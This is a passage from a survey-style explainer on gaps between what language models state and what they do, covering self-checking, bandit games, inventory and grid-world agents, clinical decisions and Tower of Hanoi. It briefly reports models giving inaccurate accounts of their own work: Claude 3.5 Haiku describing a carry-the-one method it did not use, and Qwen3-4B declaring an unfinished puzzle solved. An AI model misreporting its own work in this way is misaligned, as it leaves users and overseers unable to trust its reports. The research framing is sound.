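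A disagreement between a model's answers can still be a useful warning, even when it doesn't show which answer is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven models' probability estimates were consistent. For instance, the chance that a flight is late should equal the chance of a storm times the chance of a delay in a storm, plus the chance of no storm times the chance of a delay without one. The study compared each model's direct estimate with a figure calculated from its answers about the separate cases. In every model, larger disagreements went with larger errors. The direct estimate's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the two figures were far apart as when they nearly matched. For Gemini, the calculated figure was closer to the truth in 64% of the large disagreements, so neither method was reliably better.

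The disagreements also had different causes. GLM's estimates shifted with the wording of the question, and averaging several attempts would remove much of that noise. In four other models, including Gemini and DeepSeek, the disagreements persisted across wordings.

### Agreement and accuracy

To find out whether a model is a good judge of its own work, a tester needs to know the right answers. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge in training data affects what models say, sorts verdicts into four groups, since an answer can be right or wrong and the model can accept or reject it. Self-verification accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Here is an invented example of a model that answers 100 questions and then checks its answers:

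| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 25 | 15 | 40 |

This model agrees with itself on 79 answers, and 69 of its verdicts are correct (54 + 15). If it accepted every answer, its agreement would rise to 100%, but its verdict accuracy would fall to 60%. If it judged perfectly, it would reject all 40 of its wrong answers, so its accuracy would be 100% but its agreement only 60%. A model that makes mistakes can't be both a perfect judge and perfectly consistent, so generator–validator consistency is worth having only if the answers improve as well.

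*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures whether checking helps in practice using verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the invented example, 54 of the 79 accepted answers are right, or about 68%, compared with 60% of all answers, so the gain is about 8 percentage points. A user who had the model try again until it accepted its own answer would, with unlimited attempts, get right answers about 68% of the time instead of 60%.

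Lu and colleagues tested 21 open models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, competition mathematics and factual questions. Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from unrelated families of models. Models that solved more problems were more accurate checkers overall, but they were also more likely than weaker solvers to accept a wrong answer that they or a closely related model had written. One explanation that Lu and colleagues suggest, mainly for reasoning models, is that such models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check adds little.

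These results fit Liu's experience that models tend to accept proofs they have written. For someone relying on a model to catch its own errors, this tendency is a more serious problem than ChatGPT's rejection of 7 + 8 = 15. The user gets no warning when a model accepts a wrong answer, whereas a false rejection discards a correct answer but at least shows the user that something is wrong.

### When checking is easier

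Many researchers start from the opposite observation, that models are often better at checking answers than at producing them. They usually call this the generation–verification gap. It is a difference in accuracy between two abilities, whereas the generator–validator gap is a contradiction between two outputs. The terms aren't settled, and *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "generator-validator gap" for the difference in accuracy.

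A model can contradict itself because it checks answers better than it finds them. For example, a model asked to change one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 so that the total is 52 might propose 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, a sample answer in Li and colleagues' paper, and then correctly mark that answer as wrong. Checking it takes two multiplications and an addition, while finding a correct answer, such as 1 × 19 + 3 × 11, takes some searching.

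Checking an answer should be easier than generating one when finding it takes a long search but testing it takes a few steps. One example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but finding one in a large network can be extremely hard. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows mathematically that a model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while remaining very unlikely to generate a right one. In an experiment, a small model trained to verify Hamiltonian cycles generated no correct ones.

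Checking that 7 + 8 = 15 should be about as hard as working it out, because the natural way to check the sum is to do it again. Checking can also be harder than producing an answer, especially with a long proof, where a mistake could be in any step.

*The Future of Facts* distinguishes these computational cases from two other kinds of gap, aesthetic and factual. People can recognize great writing that they could never produce, though nobody can measure this as objectively as a sum. With facts, recognizing a name is often easier than recalling it, and a model that has to say "true" or "false" has far fewer ways to go wrong than one that has to produce the name.

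In *UQ*, models from 2025 answered 500 very hard exam questions and then judged one another's answers. They judged more accurately than they answered. But most answers to questions this hard are wrong, so a judge can score well just by rejecting them. For example, if one answer in five is right, a judge that rejects every answer is 80% accurate.

*The Future of Facts* avoids this problem by giving models equal numbers of true and false statements. GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning setting, gave the correct final score for about 50% of professional basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, so its accuracy as a judge was 84%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing would get half the true-or-false questions right but almost none of the scores. After correcting for guessing, 84% accuracy corresponds to knowing about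 68% of the results. This reduces the advantage of judging scores over producing them from 34 percentage points to about 18.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games, and Alice is right. If the model judges each claim independently, it will accept only Alice's about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's about 2% of the time. It will accept both claims about 10% of the time and neither about 18% of the time. Checking both claims is much better than asking for the score directly, but more than a quarter of the time the model fails to choose between them.

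The incorrect basketball scores were altered versions of the real ones, not GPT-5.4's own mistakes, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that models gain little from checking their own work. Some wrong answers are harder for models to reject than others. In another test, which asked whether a song held a certain position on the Billboard chart in a given week, the models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A model's own mistakes are probably among the hardest for it to reject, because they were already likely enough for it to generate.

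## Stating the right action and taking another

The knowing–doing gap resembles the failure to apply a definition, in that a model states something correctly and then produces an output that doesn't fit it. Acting adds difficulties that sorting haikus doesn't have. An agent may have to explore by trying an option that looks worse to learn about it. It has to commit to one option even when several look reasonable. It also often has to act many times in a row, so an early mistake changes the situation it faces later.

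Researchers measure the gap by scoring each decision twice, once for what the model stated and once for what it did. They usually report the share of correct statements followed by a wrong action, which means little without the same figure for incorrect statements. Suppose an agent acts wrongly after 30% of its correct statements. If it also acts wrongly after 30% of its incorrect ones, its statements probably have little effect on what it does. If it acts wrongly after 90% of its incorrect ones, the statements probably help a great deal.

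### A game with a known rule

The best-known measurement uses a problem called the multi-armed bandit. A player chooses among several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around an unknown average, and tries to collect as much as possible in a fixed number of presses. A player who always presses the button with the best record may miss a better one that gave low rewards early on or was never tried.

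The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus to the record of any button the player has seldom pressed. For each button i, the player computes

UCBᵢ = x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

where x̄ᵢ is the button's average reward so far, nᵢ is the number of times the player has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. The player then presses the button with the highest score. A button with no presses has an infinite bonus, so it always comes first. Here is an invented game with three buttons after eight presses:

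| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score | Label for pressing it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.71 | Other |
| Blue | 3 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.78 | Greedy |
| Green | 0 | None yet | Infinite | Infinite | Optimal |

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used these labels to classify actions in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. "Optimal" means the button with the highest score, and "greedy" means the highest-scoring button among those the player has already tried. They had Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, play 64 games of 50 presses each. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the right button the highest score, even if its arithmetic was slightly off.

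Gemma 2's reasoning was correct 87% of the time. According to the paper's introduction, 64% of the actions that followed correct reasoning were greedy, but the results section gives 58% greedy and 21% optimal. A caption describes the 87% as the sum of a row, which suggests that 58% and 21% are shares of all decisions. They would then correspond to about 67% and 24% of decisions with correct reasoning. On any of these readings, Gemma 2 usually computed the right scores and then pressed a different button from the one those scores supported.

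Because an untried button has an infinite score, the greedy and optimal choices can differ only while at least one button remains untried. Every greedy action counted here is therefore a failure to try a new button. To apply the rule in these cases, Gemma 2 only had to notice that a button had no presses. An agent that never tries the last button breaks the rule on every press after it has tried the others, so the 3,200 decisions are far from independent tests.

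The paper prints one reply, from a game in which Gemma 2 had pressed only two of the buttons. The model wrote out the formula, gave the unpressed buttons infinite scores, and noted that it would explore them later. It then stated that green, which it had already pressed seven times, had the highest score, and pressed green. Its action matched the last line of its reasoning, but that line contradicted the scores above it. In this experiment, a model counts as "knowing" if it computes the right scores, even if it then names the wrong button.

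The prompt told Gemma 2 to write down the UCB rule, compute every button's score and choose accordingly, so the instructions don't explain the failure. However, breaking the rule wasn't always a bad decision. On the last press of a game, for instance, the model has no chance to use what it learns from a new button, so a familiar button with a good record is often the better choice. In games with 20 buttons where the prompt asked only for a high total reward, Gemma 2 did better than UCB over 50 presses. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the games being too short for that many buttons.

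A shortage of tokens is also an unlikely explanation. Schmied and colleagues raised the limit from their usual 256 tokens per press to 2,048 for this test, and the printed reply is much shorter. If a reply contained no valid action, the software pressed a random button. With many buttons, a random press would rarely be the greedy one, so cut-off replies can't account for most of the greedy actions.

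Too little exploration seems to be the main obstacle. When Gemma 2 had to try every button once before choosing freely, it almost matched UCB. How much it explored also depended on the wording. In ordinary games with ten options, it tried about 65% of them when they were presented as colored buttons and almost 90% when they were presented as numbers.

### When the right action is uncertain

A formula gives the right action in a bandit game, but not in running a business, where a bad result may mean only that the agent lacked information. To separate such cases from failures to act on what the agent knew, Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had agents order stock for an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems can develop with demand, suppliers, freight prices, the port, product quality and the Suez Canal. The agent sees only indirect signs of them, such as waiting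 times at the port, and many of these signs are noisy. Each week, it must write down its reasoning before it can order. Sea freight costs $4 a unit by the cheaper route and takes about three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit and takes one week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

If a reference policy can read the hidden facts, an agent may fall short of it just because it doesn't know them. Deb and Krishnan's reference policy gets the same weekly figures as the agent. It uses them to update the probability of each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures, and picks the cheapest of a small set of actions. For the lower end of the scale, they used a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores every warning sign. An agent's skill is

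(cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy).

In one game, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Its skill was therefore 562 / 2,169, or 0.26, which means that it saved about a quarter of what the reference policy saved. Each model played 50 games:

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Ran short in weeks with a problem it named | Ran short in weeks with a problem it missed |
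|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models named most of the problems, usually in the week they began, but two of them did worse on average than the rule that ignores every warning. Differences in noticing problems can't explain why the models' performance varied so widely.

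The shortages are harder to interpret. Every model had shortages more often when it had named the problem than when it had missed it. Deb and Krishnan suggest that severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. They therefore don't rank models by shortage rate, and skill is the better measure.

Both agents diagnosed the disruption correctly, but Claude Sonnet 5 then ordered too little and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordered too much. In week 16 of one game, Claude Sonnet 5 identified a congested port and skipped its sea order. Its stock was at zero at the end of every week from 21 to 24, yet in week 22 it counted 104 units stuck in transit as ample supply and ordered nothing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks, then ordered 80 units when demand was about 20 a week and 117 were already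 on their way. It also paid for air freight, and its response kept adding costs after the closure ended.

Neither agent stated one order and placed another. Claude wrote that more stock was unnecessary and ordered none, so its action fit its stated plan. It went wrong in getting from the diagnosis to the plan, as a model does when it states a rule and draws the wrong conclusion from it. Part of the shortfall may come from a lack of knowledge. The reference policy has the true probabilities behind the simulation, including how likely congestion is to last another week, while the agents get only a description in words, so an agent can recognize congestion and still misjudge how long it will last.

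The detection score also has no penalty for false alarms, so an agent that listed all six problems every week would score 100%, even though its diagnoses would be useless. False alarms don't seem to explain Claude's overspending. In the games it lost to the simple rule, about nine in ten of its air orders coincided with a real disruption. Deb and Krishnan don't report a similar breakdown for Grok and DeepSeek, which named problems fastest and had the lowest skill.

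### Facts and preferences during a decision

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on a nine-by-nine grid where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole map at every step, which made it easier to check which facts the model had when it chose a move. A planning program worked out which moves were best.

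The researchers estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. They used separate queries to ask it about its surroundings, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact, such as the agent's position, from the model's internal activations.

In three closely examined decisions, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported in a separate query that the way was blocked. These are clear examples of the gap, but they were chosen because they were failures, so they don't show how common it is. A separate query may also prompt the model to work out a fact that played no part in its decision, just as the right maxim may not occur to Ryle's player at the time.

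For a measure that covers all 3,194 decisions, Okcu and colleagues combined the probes with an estimate of how much the model values each position. The belief–action gap is

R = maxₐ E[V(a)] − E[V(chosen action)],

where V(a) is the value of the position that move a leads to, and E averages over the positions that the probes consider possible. R is zero if the model makes the best move by its own estimated beliefs and values. It averaged 0.47 when the researchers forced a move immediately and 0.27 after the model had reasoned. Meanwhile, the probes became worse at reading the agent's exact position, falling from 35% accuracy to 13% on positions they hadn't seen in training. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

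The values are a weak point in this argument because the researchers inferred them from the model's moves. On new positions, the estimates predicted only 29% of the immediate moves and 45% of those made after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The gap may have shrunk partly because the second set of estimates fit the model's behavior better.

In an analysis that doesn't depend on those estimates, Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the model's choice forms. They interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and had it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 46 of the decisions, they also asked at each interruption whether each of the four neighboring cells was a wall, whether the model had the key and whether the door was open. Only 14 of the 682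 changes in the preferred move coincided with any of these six answers becoming right or wrong. In 66 of the 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

The model often abandoned a good move without losing track of its immediate surroundings. But the six facts don't determine the best move, which also depends on the route to the key or the goal, and a model can plan that route badly even when it has the nearby walls right. As with the importer, some of these failures are probably failures to work out what the facts imply.

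The model's written text does affect its moves. When the researchers inserted a sentence stating that the second-choice move was correct, the model always switched to it if the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 70%. It still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the move only about 10% of the time. This fits the printed bandit reply, in which Gemma 2 followed the last thing it had written.

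### Naming an option without committing to it

Models sometimes mention the right option and then don't choose it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine models 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment, based on clinical guidelines and published cases. The share of decisions where the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final answer wasn't fully correct ranged from 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus.

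In one common case, the guidelines allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the right one for the patient among them but asked for more information instead of choosing. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a failure to decide rather than a lack of knowledge, but listing several treatments doesn't show that the model knows which one this patient should have. The program that scored the answers looked for the correct step anywhere in the reasoning, so a passing mention counted as knowledge. Two oncologists agreed with 93% of the program's scores in a sample, but they were judging whether it had scored the answers properly, not whether the reasoning showed knowledge. The true rate of knowing the right step without choosing it may be well below 9%.

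A model can also have a small gap because it commits to actions more readily, which can make its advice more dangerous. This is why Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, and the action it chose was often wrong. It and GPT-5.5 acted too early on about 21% of the guideline questions, for example by choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. The other seven models did so on 4% to 8%.

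*Scaffolding the Strategist*, the pricing and location study, is often closer to a test of explaining and applying knowledge. Its models answered written questions about competing sellers rather than running a business. A model "carried out" a strategy if it worked through the problem correctly in the same reply, for instance by inferring a rival's costs from its prices. The study measured the gap on three such questions, with 27 replies per model in each condition.

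The published percentages imply that, of GPT-5-mini's 27 replies without special instructions, ten identified the right principle, five carried out the solution correctly, and two did both. About two would do both by chance if the two abilities were unrelated. Identifying the principle therefore gave no visible advantage, although the sample is too small to rule one out. GPT-4.1-mini never carried out the solution correctly in this condition, yet it averaged 7.7 out of 10 on one of the three questions, so a reply could fail on execution and still be mostly right.

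### Reciting an algorithm and executing it

Models can fail at long sequences of steps even when each step is simple. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and cannot put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks to another peg, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten.

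A model that fails this puzzle might not know the procedure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested that explanation by putting the algorithm in the prompt, so that reasoning models only had to execute it. They still failed at roughly the same point. The study concludes that reasoning models are limited in their ability to follow logical steps.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made the first 22 moves of the seven-disk puzzle correctly. When the move number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 23 is 10111, which ends in 1, so the smallest disk should move. Qwen3-4B instead moved disk 5 onto the smaller disk 3. It made more illegal moves, and its output ended after move 63 with a claim that the puzzle was finished, 64 moves too early.

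*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation than a breakdown in reasoning. It gave models the binary shortcut and asked for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy fell with the number of moves in the way that an accumulation of small random errors would predict. In the simplest version of this idea, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would finish seven disks with probability

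0.999¹²⁷ ≈ 0.88

but ten disks with probability

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36.

On this account, the model follows the rule almost every time and fails because the task has so many opportunities for error. In the bandit game, by contrast, Gemma 2 broke the rule on most presses.

A constant error rate doesn't explain every result, though. *The Illusion of Thinking* found that models sometimes made their first mistake earlier when the puzzle had more disks. Larger puzzles have more to keep track of, so the error rate per move may rise. In *LEAD* (2026), the model writes both its move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a good move recorded wrongly.

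Running the algorithm as code avoids these mistakes. The model only has to write a few correct lines of code, and a computer can then list all 1,023 moves correctly. If the program works, the model can express the algorithm in a usable form, and its errors when it writes out the moves itself are failures of execution. A working program doesn't show that the model could carry out the steps without the computer.

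Code would help in the bandit game for a different reason. A program that implements the UCB rule ends by picking the button with the highest score, so untried buttons don't get put off. But this works only if the agent leaves the decision to the program. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't do that when it made its fatal prayer in NetHack.

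## Why the gaps arise

Accumulated small errors can explain why a model goes wrong partway through a thousand-move puzzle, but not why GPT-4o failed on the winter poem, which needed only one rhyme for a word already in its context. Researchers have proposed several other causes, including the text models train on and the order in which their layers work. Each cause explains some gaps better than others, and the support ranges from controlled experiments to untested suggestions.

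### Predicting typical text

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token of existing text. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss,

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the token that actually comes next. The loss falls whenever the model gives that token a higher probability, however it manages to do so. Following the plot of a story helps to predict its next word, but so does imitating how such stories usually sound.

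*The Generative AI Paradox* offers four hypotheses about why models might generate better than they understand:

- The training objective rewards reproducing text directly, and rewards understanding only where it helps with that.
- Models learn from many authors at once, so their output may be typical of a kind of document but wrong in its details.
- They train on far more text than anyone can read (Wikipedia alone would take an average reader over 32 years), so they may reuse a known solution where a person would have to work one out.
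- Developers may favor designs that are good at generating, because people find generating harder and value it more.

West and colleagues tested none of these explanations. The second fits the winter poem, since "soft" is a likely word in a poem about frost even though it breaks the rhyme scheme.

The gap between explaining and applying might similarly arise because training text contains many definitions but few examples of applying them. This is doubtful for rhyme schemes, because the web has many rhyming poems. Text that states a rule and then checks a poem against it line by line is probably much rarer, but this explanation remains a guess without counts of both kinds of text.

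The evidence is firmer that the form of the training text matters. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They then trained the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. When the training text had only one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, the models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6% correctly.

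The facts were the same in both cases, so a model can absorb a text and still fail questions about it if it has seen the facts in only one form. This resembles the generation–understanding gap, but these models had to recall facts from their training data, whereas GPT-4 got questions wrong about a story that was in its prompt.

The pretraining loss also can't fully explain the gaps, because developers later train models on other goals, such as reaching correct final answers. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 was often better at checking whether a sentence met exact constraints than at writing one that did.

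### Sounds and digits hidden in tokens

A model receives each token as an entry in its vocabulary, without the letters or sounds that make it up. If "about" is a single token, nothing in the input shows that it has two syllables or that it ends like "out." The model has to learn such facts from other text, such as poems and discussions of spelling. A model can define a haiku without counting syllables, but it has to count them to write one, so the missing information directly explains some failures with haikus and rhymes.

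Tokenization doesn't fully explain the winter poem, though. GPT-4o correctly answered that "out" doesn't rhyme with "soft," so unless that was a lucky guess, it had the information about sound but didn't use it when choosing the word. Tokenization also can't explain why the models in Mancoridis and colleagues' benchmark misclassified 21% of the game-theory examples, since those concepts don't depend on spelling or sound.

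Numbers raise a similar problem. *Comprehension Without Competence* measured distances between the internal representations of numbers in LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, and found that "10" was closer to "1" (0.20) than to "9" (0.55). The model continued "9.11 is a" with words like "day" and "tragedy," but continued "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal." The paper argues that a token's representation averages over all the contexts it occurs in, which makes it hard for a model to treat 9.11 purely as a number.

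This may contribute to mistakes in comparing 9.9 with 9.11. But a prompt like "9.11 is a" contains no sign of arithmetic, and later layers can change a token's representation to suit its context. Claude Sonnet 4 got the comparison wrong when it was posed as a question but right in a lesson, so the tokens can't be the only cause.

### Using a fact takes more steps than stating it

A model only has to reproduce a familiar sentence to define a haiku. But if it has to judge whether a poem is a haiku with an immediate "yes" or "no," it must recall the rule, count the syllables in three lines and compare the counts with the rule before it writes its first token.

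Allen-Zhu and Li tested a much simpler case with their invented biographies. They trained models that could already state nearly everyone's birth month and major on questions that used these facts. The questions included whether a person was born in an even-numbered month and which of two people had the "luckier" major, according to an arbitrary ranking of 100 majors. Some models answered immediately, while others first wrote down the month or the majors.

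| Question | People used in training | Guessing | Immediate answer | Answer after writing the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-numbered birth month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Even-numbered birth month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Who has the luckier major? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

Each month was a single token for these models, so hidden letters don't explain the errors. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can't efficiently perform even one step on a stored fact without first writing the fact down. The models did eventually learn to answer the question about months, but they needed tens of thousands of examples to learn a rule with only 12 cases.

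The researchers saw the same weakness in GPT-4 in 2023. For the celebrities they chose, it could state birth dates correctly 99% of the time. But when it had to say immediately which of two had been born first, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and only 52.3% of the time, close to guessing, for those born between 1900 and 1910.

One possible reason is that a model's layers work in order. To answer "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", the model has to identify Steven Spielberg before it can look up his birth year, so the second fact has to be available in the layers after the first lookup. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it may not be available there. They trained an eight-layer model on invented facts and on two-step questions that combined some of those facts. The model learned to answer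 new two-step questions only if the second fact came from the group it had practiced combining.

By the fifth layer, the model had usually found the intermediate answer, the equivalent of "Spielberg," but the later layers then failed to look up the second fact. When a model learns a fact only from direct questions, its early layers can look it up, and the later layers only have to turn the result into output. To test this explanation, the researchers gave the later layers extra training on the missing facts, one at a time. The model then did much better on two-step questions, even though the extra training hadn't included any.

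Much larger models show a similar pattern. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron on questions like the one about *Jaws*, with reasoning turned off. It used only questions for which the model knew every separate fact. When the models had to rely on memory, they correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of those with four or more steps. When the prompt gave the facts, with invented names so that memory couldn't help, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps.

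Having the facts in the prompt doesn't always help this much. In another test, Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. The models could almost always name a direct neighbor, but they named a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task is harder than following a chain of facts because the model has to choose among branches and exclude points that are also one step away.

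A model can use extra tokens to do more computation even if they contain no reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) When the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each question, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on two-step questions rose from 17% to 31%. The numbers gave no hint of the answer, so the model probably knew many facts that it couldn't combine without the extra tokens. Models were also better at adding several separate facts than at following the same number of facts in sequence, which is consistent with the order of the steps causing much of the difficulty.

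How a model learned facts also affects whether it can combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models such as GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned through extra training, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. Real facts usually appear in many contexts in the training data, which may make them easier to combine.

Ordinary text may also give models little practice in combining facts. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested models of up to 8 billion parameters that had only been through pretraining. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. The largest transformers, the standard type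 of language model, reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also included about 500 tokens of unrelated text. The models that Detkov and colleagues tested got every two-step question right when the prompt gave the facts, but they were much larger and had further training, and either difference could explain their success.

Some tasks require several steps, which explains many failures to apply a definition, and some contradictory verdicts, when the model has to answer immediately. This is a poor explanation for Gemma 2's behavior in the bandit game, because the model had already written out the correct scores before it pressed the wrong button.

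### Facts that work in one direction

Sometimes a model can't use a fact because the question reverses it, a problem researchers call the reversal curse. In a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, cited in *Comprehension Without Competence*, GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of the reverse questions, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

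Allen-Zhu and Li found an even larger difference in their controlled experiment. Their biographies began with the person's name, and the models could almost never recall the name from the other facts, even when given all of them. Only training text that put some of the facts before the name helped. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next one 65.9% of the time, but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. It was better at finding the previous verse in the Bible, where it could write down the given verse's number, subtract one and recall the verse with that number.

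One simple explanation is next-token training. A sentence that begins with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother's name teaches the model to predict her name from his, but gives it no practice at predicting his name from hers. Other training methods can improve answers in the reverse direction, but *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little evidence that the model then has one fact it can use both ways, and it seemed to store each direction separately.

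If models also store a definition separately from the patterns they use to write examples, they could be in the same position as Ben with his haikus. The reversal experiments make this plausible, but they tested links between names and facts, so they don't show that models store concepts this way.

### Explaining one method and using another

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They looked for patterns of internal activity, called features, that respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. They also followed how these features influenced one another.

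The model used two routes at once. One was approximate, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, since the model had in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, which is the method taught in schools. But when they traced the calculation in this conversation, they found the same two routes as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different process, in which training strengthened whatever produced the right number.

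This is good evidence that a model can describe one method while using another. It is weaker evidence about the gap between explaining and applying, because the sum was right and carrying the 1 is a valid way to add. The explanation was false only as an account of what the model had done. To show that separate routes cause errors, researchers would need to trace a case in which a model states a rule and then breaks it.

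Even with separate routes, an explanation can guide later work, because once written it becomes part of the text the model is continuing. When Kim and colleagues put the relevant facts in the prompt, most of the mistakes at the easier level of their test disappeared.

The Anthropic researchers also found an example closer to the generation–understanding gap. They asked the model to join the first letters of four words, which spelled "BOMB", and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word and a sentence of its answer before it refused to continue. It had extracted the letters separately without combining them into an internal representation of the word, so it initially produced the word without representing its meaning.

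### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A model's internal activity can contain information that its answers don't reflect. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge and measure it by pairing every right answer to a question with every wrong one. The score is

K = (pairs in which the right answer ranks higher) / (all pairs).

They calculated this score in several ways. Some used the model's outputs, such as the probability of generating an answer or of judging it true. Another used a probe they had trained on other questions to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right.

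One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. The list had two right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo," and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Google's Gemma 2 9B was to generate them put the right answer first in three of the eight pairs. Ranking them by how likely Gemma was to judge them true did so in five. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, even though Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

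Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score based on outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 7% of questions, the model never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones.

However, ranking answers correctly is a lenient standard for knowledge. For the Volvo question, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being right, and it gave "Volvo" 8.0%, barely more than the 6.5% for "BMW Group." The probe may also have learned from its training what right answers to such questions usually look like. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest from 1,000 attempts raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the options.

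Hidden knowledge fits the generator–validator gap best, because all three models were better at judging answers than at generating them. It could also help explain a knowing–doing gap, such as the one in the grid game. But finding information inside a model doesn't explain why the model fails to use it. Zhang and colleagues' experiment on two-step questions suggests one reason: the intermediate fact is present, but the later layers haven't learned to use it.

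### The claim that the architecture is to blame

*Comprehension Without Competence* makes the strongest claim about the cause, arguing that a gap between explaining and doing is unavoidable in a transformer trained to predict the next token, and that more data, larger models or better prompts won't remove it. The claim covers models working without tools or written reasoning steps, though the paper predicts similar limits for reasoning models.

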